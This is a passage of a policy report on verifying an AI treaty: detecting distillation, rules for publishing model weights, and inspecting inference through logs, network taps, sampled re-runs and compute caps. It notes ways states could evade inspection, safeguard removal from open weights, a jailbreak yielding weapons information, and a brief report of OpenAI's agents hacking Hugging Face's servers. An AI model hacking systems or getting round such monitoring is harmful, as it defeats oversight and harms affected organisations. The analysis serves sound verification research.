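The treaty's technical body could then test accusations that are now supported only by a competitor's claims. A provider would give it a sample of the suspicious records, the method used to link the accounts, and the error rates of its detectors. The body's staff could check whether the method also flags honest customers, and ask providers in other countries whether they saw the same activity. Chinese providers would have the same right to complain about American developers.

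The records hold private conversations and sometimes state secrets, as Moonshot's forwarded requests show. The body should therefore work mostly with links between accounts and the timing and volume of requests, and read the text of requests only when it can't settle a case otherwise.

It could also look for the answers in declared training data, which no provider can do alone. A provider would store a short fingerprint of each passage its model writes, calculated so that nobody can recover the text from it. MIRI's draft already requires states to report the training data for runs above 10²² FLOP, so the body could calculate fingerprints for that data and look for matches. With one 32-byte fingerprint for every 100 tokens, DeepSeek's service in early 2025 would have produced

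168 billion ÷ 100 × 32 bytes ≈ 54 gigabytes a day,

or about 20 terabytes a year, which is cheap to store. The method would work for purchased conversations as well as direct queries. Common phrases and standard pieces of code would produce false matches, so the body would need to find many distinctive passages before drawing a conclusion.

Fingerprints wouldn't reveal that a developer had used a rival's model only to grade its student's work, and inspectors can't look for them in data that a state conceals. A run as small as DeepSeek's distillation of R1 also falls below the reporting threshold. The treaty could formally cover such runs by requiring a report on any large set of foreign model outputs used in training, whatever the size of the run. States that meant to cheat would ignore the rule, but if a failure to report became known, other parties would have grounds for a challenge inspection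 without having to prove how much the student had gained.

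## Setting rules for publishing model weights

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can obtain them lawfully instead of stealing them, including states that a treaty bars from repeating the training. Nobody can withdraw the weights once people have copied them. Anyone can also distil a published model without leaving query records for a provider to check. Drafters can limit publication by training compute or by tested capability, impose a delay, restrict the weights to vetted users, or set no limit. A capability test before publication is probably the best of these options, because a compute limit misses models distilled from more capable ones.

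### How far published models lag

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on its capability index. Keeping a leading closed model's weights secret therefore protects most of its abilities for only about four months, after which a state can download an open model that is roughly as good. The lag may be longer for particular skills, such as hacking.

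The lag also depends on decisions by a few companies. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba released the latest version of its flagship Qwen model without publishing its weights. If other Chinese developers did the same, the lag would grow even without a treaty.

A treaty could try to lengthen the lag by setting a lower compute limit for models that developers may publish. Suppose they may train with up to 10²⁴ FLOP but publish only models that took 10²³ or less. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling threefold each year, published models will match today's 10²⁴ FLOP models after

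log 10 ÷ log 3 ≈ 2.1 years.

Distillation shortens this time.

Training compute is also a poor guide to how capable current open models are. ChinaTalk (2026), citing Epoch AI, reports that the Chinese models with the most training compute used roughly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a twenty-fifth of the estimate for Grok 4. Yet Kimi K3 is only 5 points behind Claude Fable 5 on Epoch's index. A compute limit meant to keep open models well behind the leading models would have to be very low, and drafters would have to keep lowering it.

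### How existing rules treat published weights

The table compares three sets of government rules with MIRI's draft.

| Rule | Status in November 2026 | Main thresholds | Treatment of published weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | 10²⁵ FLOP | Lighter duties below the threshold, full duties above it |
| US rule of January 2025 | Withdrawn | 10²⁶ FLOP | Exempt |
| China's Announcement 48 | Draft, but exporters must already register | 10²⁶ FLOP, 2 trillion parameters or a global top-ten ranking | Exempt once public, with an automatic licence proposed for new releases |
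| MIRI's draft treaty | Proposal | 10²⁴ FLOP | People may go on using models that are older than the treaty |

The EU AI Act (2024) presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The Act excuses developers of open-source models from some paperwork, unless the model poses a systemic risk. Developers of systemic-risk models must test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Testing before release still works when the weights are published, but some of the other duties are hard to apply. A developer can't secure a file that anyone may download, and it may never hear of an incident on somebody else's computer. The European Commission can request a recall, but this won't reach the copies people have already made.

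The American rule was an export control on the weights of "certain advanced closed-weight" models, issued by BIS, the agency that runs such controls. The law firm Akin's summary, *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion*, confirms that the rule left out weights freely available to the public. BIS announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule. The control on weights formally ended on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

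China's proposal would require a licence to export the weights, source code or architecture of a model that meets any one of the three thresholds in the table, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026). The official text excludes technology already in the public domain, whether through open-source release or academic papers (MOFCOM, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号 就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》公开征求意见并对相关技术出口实施临时登记管理*, 2026).

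ITHome's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026) reproduces in full the ministry's answers on how it would treat new releases. Open-source releases would get an automatic licence, so developers could mostly go ahead once they had reported them. Foreign customers could use a restricted model through an app or a provider's service without any licence. But a company that installed the model on a foreign customer's own servers would need an ordinary licence, so giving the weights to one foreign customer would be harder than releasing them openly.

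The exemption for published weights is odd, but it follows from the purpose of export controls, which is to keep technology from particular recipients. There is little reason to control something everyone already has. A treaty that limits capability can't copy the exemption, because a developer could then escape the limit by publishing its model's weights.

### The debate over openness

In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, urged policymakers not to prohibit open-weight models. In their letter, CBS News reports, the companies accept that the models have "real and distinct risks", but argue that open models make advanced AI accessible to more people and let outsiders find and repair faults. They also argue that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use.

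The attack on Hugging Face supports the last point. After OpenAI's agents hacked into its servers, Hugging Face tried to reverse-engineer the attack with closed models, including Claude Opus and Fable. The models' safeguards misclassified the work as an attempted exploit and blocked it, so Hugging Face used open-weight models to help investigate.

Anthropic didn't sign the letter. A few days later Amodei disputed the claim that open weights make it easier to develop safeguards, writing that "it seems at least as likely to me that the opposite will be true". He has a commercial interest in closed models, and NVIDIA has one in open models because it sells chips to the people who run them.

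The evidence on safeguards favours Amodei. The security company Mindgard got dangerous information about weapons and attacks out of Moonshot's open-weight Kimi 2.6 in just a week. Users get around the safeguards of closed models too, but a provider can notice the misuse and respond. Anthropic, for example, found and banned accounts that had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. The developer of an open-weight model can't see or stop such use. Ding and Anderson also cite researchers at the security company CrowdStrike, who say that hackers used DeepSeek's model to attack organisations in 14 countries.

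The letter is most persuasive about abilities that attackers already have, because keeping a model from defenders then helps only the attackers. It is much less persuasive about new abilities, because publication would give them to both sides on the same day, and defenders need time to repair their systems. Anthropic tries to give defenders that time by offering Mythos Preview only to selected organisations for defensive security work. But Hugging Face was in the middle of an investigation, and access that took weeks to approve would have been useless to it.

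Some Chinese developers now reduce a model's dangerous abilities before they publish its weights. Tencent cut back the cyber functions of its Hy4 model, and Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro. This protects better than training a model to refuse, because the ability stays in the weights and anyone who removes the refusal training can use it. If the model lacks the ability, its owner has to teach it, though a capable owner may manage that within a post-training cap. Xiaojian Li, founder of the safety company Fangcun AI, says leaving dangerous material out of training is a good balance between cost and effectiveness, "but it's not perfect".

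Testing what a model can do without its safeguards matters more for an open model than for a closed one, because the developer cannot correct a mistake after publishing the weights. Yet Tech Brew reports that the White House framework for testing leading models before release covers only closed models. It suggests that one reason is that anyone can strip the safeguards from open weights, which would make a safety review "pretty toothless". That objection applies to a review of the safeguards, but not to a review of what the model can do without them.

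### One model under five rules

Suppose a developer trains a base model with 10 billion active parameters, out of 200 billion in total, on as much text as DeepSeek used for V3. This takes about 8.9 × 10²³ FLOP, just under the 10²⁴ that MIRI's draft allows. The developer then trains the model on 90 billion tokens of answers from a rival's leading model, which adds 0.6 per cent to the total. It now wants to publish the resulting weights.

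| Rule | What inspectors check | Who gains most | What happens to this model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute limit of 10²⁴ FLOP | Records of the training run | Developers with good methods or a good teacher | Everyone gets it at once |
| Capability test | The finished weights, without safeguards | Developers of less capable models | Everyone gets it only if it passes |
| One-year delay | The dates of first release and publication | Defenders, and the developer selling access | Everyone gets it after a year |
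| Vetted users only | The recipients and their security | Approved institutions | A few get it, and everyone does if one copy leaks |
| No limit | Nothing beyond the training itself | States that can't train such a model | Everyone gets it at once |

The compute limit fails because it leaves out the teacher's contribution. The EU AI Act goes a little further by counting the compute used to generate synthetic training data. If the teacher has 100 billion active parameters, writing 90 billion tokens takes about 1.8 × 10²² FLOP. That raises this model's total by another 2 per cent, which still leaves it under the limit.

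If the rule also counted the compute used to train the teacher, a teacher that took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would put every one of its students about 500 times over the limit. But inspectors would have to know which model was the teacher, and the developer would have a strong reason to hide it. The rule would also catch harmless students, including small models that only sort a company's mail.

A limit on parameters, like the one in China's proposal, would be even worse at catching distilled models, because developers often distil to make a model smaller. ChinaTalk also points out that the number of parameters is a design choice, so developers could aim for just under 2 trillion.

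A **capability test** works in this case because it measures what a model can do, regardless of how it gained the ability. Inspectors would need the weights, but a developer about to publish them risks little by sharing them, so inspection mostly stops conflicting with secrecy. Inspectors would still have to protect the weights of any model that failed.

Testers should fine-tune the model, remove its refusals and run it in a good harness. A reasonable amount of compute for the fine-tuning is 10²² FLOP, the most anyone could use under MIRI's draft without reporting it. The test will still sometimes miss a dangerous ability. If developers submit three dangerous models a year and the test has a 10 per cent chance of missing each one, the chance that at least one gets through is 27 per cent in the first year and 79 per cent over five years. The pass mark should therefore leave a wide margin.

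China's top-ten threshold is also a kind of capability limit, but a treaty shouldn't copy it. ChinaTalk notes that the draft names no ranking body, that rankings often disagree, and that a place in the top ten on one narrow measure might be enough to qualify. One of the measures is how often people use a model, which has little to do with danger. A ranking also doesn't measure how dangerous a model is in absolute terms, so the threshold could cover a harmless tenth-best model one year and miss a dangerous eleventh-best model a few years later.

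Inspectors could easily enforce a **delay** because the dates when a model is first offered and when its weights are published are both public. If every open developer had to wait a year after first offering a model, the average lag of open models would grow from four months to about 16. Defenders could use that time to find and fix weaknesses the model can exploit. But the weights might be stolen during the delay, and a delay doesn't help with dangers that nobody can fix in a year. During a five-year pause, the model in the example would still be public for four years. The treaty would also have to count the year from general sale, or a developer could start it early with a token release to a few people.

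**Vetted access** works only if every recipient keeps the weights secure. Meta shared LLaMA's weights with approved recipients, and they leaked within weeks. If each of 200 recipients has an independent 1 per cent chance of a leak in a year, the chance of at least one leak is 87 per cent. Recipients could instead use the model on the developer's servers, which would protect the weights but still allow distillation. Vetting also gives a great deal of power to whoever chooses the recipients. If the United States and China chose them, other states might see the treaty as a way of keeping AI to themselves.

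MIRI's draft comes closest to setting **no limit**, since it relies mainly on the training cap to prevent anyone from making a dangerous model. A large advantage of free publication for a treaty is that nobody needs to steal a published model. A weaker state might also be more willing to sign if it shared in the results of others' training.

These rules depend on the cap being low enough, and distillation makes that harder to judge. If a published student model turns out to be more capable than drafters expected of a 10²⁴ FLOP model, every state will have it before anyone can lower the cap. Each downloader could also add about 10²³ FLOP of training before reaching the limit.

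A treaty should require a test and a delay of several months before a developer publishes the weights of a model that is close to the cap or was distilled from a much larger teacher. The test can block the release of models with abilities that defenders cannot counter, and the delay gives defenders time to prepare for other abilities. Small models trained without such a teacher could be exempt. This would spare most of the researchers and small companies that benefit from open weights, though a developer could still lie about its teacher.

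### Models published before the treaty

MIRI's draft doesn't try to recall weights that are already public. Governments could make the main hosting sites remove them, but this would inconvenience ordinary users far more than a state with its own copies.

The models already public also set a practical lower bound for the capability test. Forbidding a developer to publish a model that can do nothing new would burden honest users without protecting anyone. The treaty could therefore allow any new model whose dangerous abilities don't exceed those of the best models published before it.

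This rule needs an exception for models that make an existing ability usable on far fewer chips. Kimi K3's weights need at least 18 H100s to hold them, but a distilled model with 200 billion parameters would need only three, well below the 16 that MIRI's draft lets people keep without declaring them. If the distilled model matched K3 at hacking, many more people could use that ability, even though the model would do nothing that AI couldn't do before. Inspectors should therefore compare models that run on similar hardware.

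Any exemption for old models also gives developers a reason to publish quickly. ChinaTalk argues that Announcement 48 creates this incentive because it exempts models released before the rule becomes final. At the time, only four Chinese models had more than 2 trillion parameters, but The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that Alibaba plans models with 5 to 10 trillion.

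China required exporters to register from the day it published the draft, which gives the ministry a record but doesn't prevent a rush to release models. etnet's *【ＡＩ】玉淵譚天：DeepSeek及MiniMax已完成開源和海外授權使用* (2026) cites a Chinese state-media account as saying that within a week DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and completed open-source releases and overseas licensing. A treaty could instead set an earlier cut-off, such as the day negotiations begin, and give no exemption to models published after it. The weights would still be public, but the treaty could penalise the developer and forbid anyone to train the model further.

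The most dangerous models that predate a treaty are those whose owners have kept them closed. When a pause begins, the leading companies will hold models trained with hundreds of times more compute than MIRI's draft allows. If the treaty exempted all existing models, an owner could lawfully publish one of these, perhaps because it was going out of business or wanted to hurt a competitor. The treaty should explicitly ban this. Violations would be easy to detect because publication is visible, and the ban would be a small burden on owners as long as they wanted to keep the weights secret anyway. But governments could only punish a violation after the weights were out, so they would also need the power to take custody of a failing company's weights.

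## Extending inspection from training to the running of models

A state that steals, distils or downloads a capable model gains nothing until it runs the model on chips, so a treaty meant to limit this use has to inspect inference as well as training. At a declared data centre, inspectors could probably find out which models the chips run, once engineers have built and tested equipment that is still mostly at the design stage. Measuring how much each model is used is harder, and judging what it is used for is harder still. A cap on total computing capacity avoids these questions, but it restricts harmless uses as much as dangerous ones.

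### Which model, how much and what for

Inspectors can check whether the declared model produced an answer by running that model on the same input and comparing the results. They need to check only a sample of the data centre's work, and each comparison gives a fairly clear result.

To establish how much a model runs, inspectors have to account for everything the chips did, because they can't find undeclared work by sampling the work that the operator declared. By the earlier estimate, 10,000 GB300s could run about 280,000 copies of a large stolen model on long tasks, so an unexplained 1 per cent of that capacity would be enough for 2,800 copies, nearly three times as many as the ten hacking teams would need. Inspectors can't predict a chip's output to within 1 per cent, since better software alone raised the B200's output by about 1.7 times in six weeks.

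The purpose of a computation is the hardest to establish because the same one can serve good and bad ends. A request to find flaws in a program looks much the same whether it comes from the company that maintains the program or from a military unit that wants to break into it. Inspectors would have to read the request, and often know who sent it and what they did with the answer. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft for MIRI (Cankaya, 2026), describes the secret use of a permitted model for a forbidden purpose as the most challenging violation to defend against. Its examples of forbidden purposes include influence campaigns, fraud and helping unapproved users with biological or chemical weapons.

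### Registers, logs and taps

The table compares six methods that a treaty could combine.

| Method | Readiness | Main cost | What inspectors learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register of permitted models | Usable now | Keeping records | Which models a state admits to having |
| Sealed logs | Usable now | Storage | Nothing, until they ask to check an item |
| Network taps | On sale, but not in a form that rivals could both trust | Devices, guards and installation | That data passed, but not its content |
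| Re-running a sample | Works in experiments | A secure room and its computers | Whether each item passed |
| Limits on links between chips | Probably needs only minor changes to existing equipment | Less flexible data centres | How the chips are connected |
| Inference-only chips | Need early research and development | New hardware | The number and type of chips |

A register holds a cryptographic hash of each permitted model's weights, which is a short string calculated from the weights file. Changing a single weight changes the hash completely, and nobody can recover the weights from it. Cankaya would also have developers register their harnesses and deposit hashes of the model versions they save during training.

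A hash can show that two files are identical, but not that one model derives from another. If a thief trains a stolen model even slightly, its hash no longer matches the original's. The register should therefore require a training record for every new model, so that a thief would have to forge one. A secure computer could also compare the weights of new models with those already registered. Neither check would expose a model distilled from another, because it has new weights and a genuine training record.

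To keep sealed logs, the operator stores every input and output and immediately sends inspectors a hash of each batch. Inspectors can later ask to check any batch and use its hash to tell whether the operator has changed it. The amount of data is manageable. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) reports that OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, handles about 2 trillion tokens a day. At four bytes per token, that is 8 terabytes a day, or about 2.9 petabytes a year, which would fit on about 150 large hard disks.

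But the operator writes the log and can leave things out. A network tap makes omissions much harder. In Cankaya's design, a tap on the optical fibre between a group of servers and the outside world hashes everything that passes and sends inspectors only the hashes. A glass splitter gives a copy of the tap's signal to the operator, who can recalculate the hashes and confirm that the tap sends nothing else. The operator's equipment then re-sends the signal with different timing, in case the inspectors' device has hidden a message in the pulses of light. Neither side has to trust the other's chips, and both need to inspect only the splitters and other simple optical parts, which contain no electronics that the other side could secretly control.

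*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a similar device. If the operator can later match all the recorded traffic to declared work, inspectors can be confident that the chips did nothing else. The proposal leaves open which work a treaty should allow.

Inference is easier to tap than training, because a few hundred chips can run a model on their own and exchange little more than text with the outside. Training may require a perimeter around an entire cluster. Stock exchanges and security agencies already use network taps, and Deutsche Börse has 60 installed in Frankfurt. However, data centres also send and receive files, software updates and administrators' commands, and it isn't yet clear whether an operator could account for all of this traffic. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* recommends starting with a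 demonstration on inference alone.

A tap might still miss a hidden model that sends out very little data. To catch such a model, Cankaya suggests an optional memory challenge. Inspectors fill the servers' spare memory with random data, then request random pieces of it with a deadline too short for the servers to fetch them from elsewhere. A large model's weights take up hundreds of gigabytes, so they wouldn't fit into memory that is already full. Filling the fast memory of a group of servers would take tens of minutes, and filling their disks would take hours. Engineers have only begun to experiment with this method.

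### Re-running a random sample

To check the log, inspectors pick some of the hashes at random. The operator takes the matching inputs, outputs and weights to a sealed room inside its data centre. The room holds at least three separate computer systems, one trusted by the operator, one by the inspectors and one by a third party. Each runs the declared model on the inputs. The machine that does the heavy calculation never receives the operator's claimed output, so it can't return that output without doing the calculation. A smaller, more secure computer compares the claimed output with the calculated one. If the three systems agree, only a verdict leaves the room.

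If a share p of the logged items is forbidden and inspectors check k of them at random, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If 1 per cent of items are forbidden and inspectors check 300 at random, their chance of finding at least one forbidden item is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent. The table gives the chance for smaller shares and larger samples.

| Forbidden share of the log | 300 items checked | 3,000 items | 30,000 items |
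|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| 0.1% | 26% | 95% | Nearly 100% |
| 0.01% | 3% | 26% | 95% |

The size of the data centre makes practically no difference to the sample size needed, provided the site handles far more items than the inspectors check, so sampling takes little compute even at large sites. Cankaya gives an example of 3,200 conversations of 6,000 tokens each, on a model with 100 billion active parameters. At 2 FLOP per active parameter for each token, processing them takes 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, which one H100 could do in less than three hours at the useful speed assumed earlier.

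Inspectors who don't trust any AI chips could use ordinary processors instead. Cankaya estimates that three could do the arithmetic for this sample in a day, and that about 275 could check ten times as many conversations of 100,000 tokens each. The second estimate seems to assume that the processors run at full speed. If they ran at 60 per cent of it, as assumed for the smaller sample, about 460 would be needed. Imitating an AI chip's exact behaviour multiplies both numbers by at least ten, so the checks would need at least 30 processors for the smaller sample and 4,600 for the larger. Large states that signed a treaty could afford even 4,600.

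Sampling works best against cheating that continues for many days, and would probably miss an operation that lasted one afternoon. By the earlier estimate, 100,000 older chips could run 2 million copies of a large model on short tasks. A thousand hacking agents would be 0.05 per cent of those copies. If they produced the same share of the log and inspectors checked 300 items a day, the inspectors would have a 14 per cent chance of picking at least one of the agents' items on the first day and a 95 per cent chance within 20 days.

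Picking a forbidden item isn't the same as recognising it, though. If the operator declared a permitted model but ran a stolen one, the answers won't match. If it used a permitted model for a forbidden purpose, they match perfectly, and detection depends on a program or a person reading them. When readers recognise only a share s of the forbidden items, the chance becomes

1 − (1 − p × s)ᵏ.

If readers correctly flag only 10 per cent of the offending items they check (s = 10 per cent), the chance that 300 checks will catch at least one falls from 95 to 26 per cent. If the same readers wrongly flag 1 per cent of innocent items, they will raise about ten false alarms for every correct one. Sampling is therefore much better at checking which model ran than why it was run.

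### Rounding differences between chips

Re-running a model on the same input often gives a different answer, even when the original answer was honest. Chips store numbers with limited precision and round after each step, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Different chips and software add them in different orders, and even one server may change the order when it handles more requests at once. A tiny difference can change which token the model picks, and all the text after it. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a model with 235 billion parameters answered the same question 1,000 times on the same software and gave 80 different answers, even though it always picked the token it rated most likely. For the same reason, *Hawkeye* (2026) concludes that simply comparing outputs is not enough.

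One solution is to tolerate small differences, as Rinberg and colleagues do when they check answers for hidden weights. Karvonen and colleagues use much the same method, in which the inspectors know the random numbers that the operator's model used to pick its tokens. More than 98 per cent of the operator's tokens match the inspectors'. If each token independently had a 98 per cent chance of matching, an honest 600-token answer would match completely only about once in 180,000 times. The method therefore scores how far each mismatch is from the expected choice and averages the scores over many tokens. It could reliably detect weights compressed to 4-bit precision after as few as 300 tokens.

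The test is weaker when honest operators might be using more than one type of chip. With two Nvidia chips, the A100 and the H200, the normal differences were larger and a small change in how randomly one model picked its tokens was hard to detect, though large changes still stood out. Swapping in an entirely different model should usually be a large change, so missing small changes matters less for finding a stolen model than for finding small amounts of hidden work or data.

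Cankaya tried to remove the tolerance. On Nvidia chips, rerunning a model usually gives exactly the same results if the operator records five things: the type of chip, the exact weights, how the model is divided among chips, the software, and how many requests the chip handled together at each step. Most of these rarely change, and recording them doesn't slow the model. Cankaya also wrote a program that imitates the chips' rounding on an ordinary processor. In one test on part of a 4-billion-parameter model, all 71 million intermediate values matched exactly.

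Exact matching can expose secret requests added to a declared batch, because they usually change the rounding errors in the declared answers. Sometimes the errors don't change, especially with long inputs. Software from DeepSeek is designed to give the same result regardless of the number of requests, which hides this evidence of extra work. A treaty could require software that preserves it.

The results are promising but narrow. Cankaya's program doesn't yet imitate models that use only some of their weights for each token, as most leading models do. Repeated runs of several such models on real chips did match, but those of Kimi K2 Thinking differed because its compressed format causes some numbers to be added in an unpredictable order. The experiments didn't cover training, and they used only Nvidia hardware, so they can't show that the method works on the Huawei chips that China increasingly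 uses.

Other ways of checking also have problems with trust or rounding. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) points out that security features inside chips require inspectors to trust the manufacturer, and that methods tied to particular graphics chips don't cover Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips. Full cryptographic proofs of inference don't require that trust, but they cover a version of the model that calculates with simpler numbers. The real model can diverge from this version over a long answer, in which case even an honest operator can't produce a proof.

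### Chips that run models but can't easily train them

A treaty could make some chips unsuitable for training instead of checking each task. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links to each other and very slow links to everything else. At the rate DeepSeek reported for the chips that generate its models' output, 128 chips would produce about 1 megabyte of text per second. Inputs on OpenRouter are on average nine times as long as outputs, so the group would need about 10 megabytes per second for both.

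Groups that train one model together have to keep exchanging updates to its weights. For a model of DeepSeek-V3's size, one full exchange at two bytes per weight is 1.3 terabytes, which would take about 37 hours at 10 megabytes per second. Ordinary training needs thousands of exchanges. Training methods that exchange less data or do so less often would make a limit on connection speed less effective, and Scher and Thiergart expect improvements in such methods to make verification harder.

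The limit is much less effective at preventing someone from improving a stolen model. At the chip speeds in MIRI's draft, a single group of 128 H100s could reach the post-training cap of 10²³ FLOP in about nine days without using its outside links. The limit also doesn't stop the group from running the model, because it is designed to leave enough capacity for that.

Inference-only chips would reduce the number of chips that inspectors have to watch for training, but a thief who only wanted to run a stolen model could still use them. They could also generate the attempts used in reinforcement learning, so that ordinary chips would only be needed to update the weights.

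### What inspection at declared sites can't see

Baker and colleagues distinguish undeclared work at known data centres from work at hidden ones. Taps and memory challenges may expose the former, but none of the methods described so far can find hidden chips. If a state runs a stolen model on chips that inspectors don't know about, no log will record it, and a larger sample won't help.

To find undeclared chips, a treaty has to depend on tracking chips from the factory, inspecting sites, intelligence and whistleblowers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes physical inspection as usable now, but labour-intensive and unable to monitor a site continuously. Tracking also can't cover every kind of chip. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) covers only specialised AI chips and leaves open whether consumer graphics cards and ordinary processors could also be used to break an agreement.

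Inspectors should expect to miss some small uses of chips even if the tracking works well. About a hundred older chips could support a modest hacking operation, and any threshold low enough to catch it would also bring many universities and ordinary companies under inspection. A treaty can do more about uses that need thousands of chips for months.

### Capping total capacity

A cap on computing capacity limits how fast all of a state's or company's chips could calculate together:

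total capacity = sum of (number of chips × rated speed).

*How to Catch a GPU* notes that agreements can set thresholds in total operations or in processing speed. A limit on speed applies to training and inference alike, so inspectors only have to count the chips and know their types, and don't need to see any weights, logs or conversations.

The drawback of such a cap is that it applies equally to a hospital and a hacking team. The earlier estimates were 10 million copies to serve a whole economy and 30,000 to run a research programme. A state with enough chips for its economy could therefore run more than 300 such research programmes instead. A cap low enough to restrain dangerous uses would require ordinary users to give up a great deal. Drafters would also have to keep lowering it as software improved.

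### The American rule on overseas data centres

The United States adopted a limit of this kind on 19 November 2026, when its new rule on overseas data centres took effect. Earlier controls did not stop Chinese companies from renting American chips abroad, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). Under the new rule, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that controlled chips will go to a data centre that gives a company based in China or another restricted country access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance".

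This unit multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it works on. An H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so it scores about 15,800, and the threshold is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips.

The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, puts it at about 750 H100s or H200s.

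The rule is meant to make it harder for these companies to train advanced models, according to a passage quoted by Johnson (2026) in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. Yet the threshold counts all the capacity a company can use, whether for training or inference. The main exception is for commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops, so the rule still depends partly on what the capacity is used for.

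The threshold is high for a treaty meant to restrict training. At the speeds in MIRI's draft, 760 H100s could reach the draft's 10²⁴ FLOP training cap in about 15 days. By the earlier estimates, the same chips could also run about 15,000 copies of a large model on short tasks, half the number assumed for a research programme.

The unit, like the threshold in MIRI's draft, doesn't account for memory, so the H100 and the H200 have the same rating even though the H200 is much better at fast inference. A treaty that used this unit would need a separate limit on memory.

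National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that capacity at separate sites is added together if the data centres are linked, which includes sharing resources or workloads. This makes sense for training, where the chips have to work together. But copies of a finished model can run at unconnected sites, so a treaty concerned with inference should count all the capacity a company rents, whether or not the sites are linked.

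The rule is more useful to drafters as an example of how to gather information. It requires suppliers and data centres to check who owns their customers. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) advises that they may also need to know about their customers' customers. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a supplier is presumed to know of a forbidden use if the data centre won't provide the information. The rule can also apply to chips that are already installed if the data centre later starts to serve a restricted company. A treaty could adopt both provisions, so that refusing to answer would count against an operator and a lawful purchase wouldn't excuse a later change of use.

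It's too early to say how well the rule works. VOA reports that some data centres that already serve restricted companies have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted by VOA, expects the effect to vary because Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on overseas Nvidia chips than other Chinese developers do. An export control also binds only people who use American technology. A treaty would have to cover Huawei's chips too, and give China the same right to count American chips.

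### Privacy, commerce and military secrecy

The privacy objection is that inspectors, or their machines, would read people's conversations. With random sampling, this would rarely happen to any one person. If OpenRouter's traffic consists of conversations of about 6,000 tokens, it handles roughly 330 million a day, and a daily sample of 3,200 would include about one in 100,000. Someone who had ten conversations a day could expect one to be sampled about every 28 years. Any sampled text would stay in the sealed room.

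The larger risk to privacy is the log itself, because operators must keep conversations that they might otherwise delete. Hackers could steal it, and a government could search it for its own purposes. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that verification could concentrate information and power. They suggest limiting verification to large-scale computing and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement that works through the chips. A treaty should also set a date for deleting the log, although inspectors would then have less time to find old violations.

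Companies' main concerns are cost and trade secrets. Cankaya thinks the equipment must cost less than 10 per cent of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 per cent. At the price implied by MIRI's draft, 100,000 H100s cost about $3.1 billion, so the 10 per cent limit would be $310 million and the 1 per cent target $31 million. Nobody can be confident of meeting these goals before a full trial. Trade secrets are easier to protect, provided the sealed room works, because the operator can watch everything that leaves it.

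Technical faults also threaten a company's reputation. If faults made one honest item in 1,000 fail its check, a daily sample of 3,200 items would produce about three false suspicions. Inspectors and operators would first need to test the system together and agree on how to investigate a failed check before treating it as cheating.

Military secrecy is the hardest objection to answer. Few governments would let a rival's equipment into a data centre that plans operations or analyses intelligence, however little information the equipment was supposed to release. But if a treaty exempted military sites completely, a state could run a stolen model there.

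A reasonable compromise would be to give each state a fixed allowance of military chips. Inspectors would count the chips entering and leaving military sites without learning what they ran, while commercial sites would accept the closer checks. Only a small allowance would keep a state from moving a large research programme out of inspectors' sight, and states might not agree to one. Even a small allowance would probably cover a 72-chip system, which could run a thousand hacking agents.
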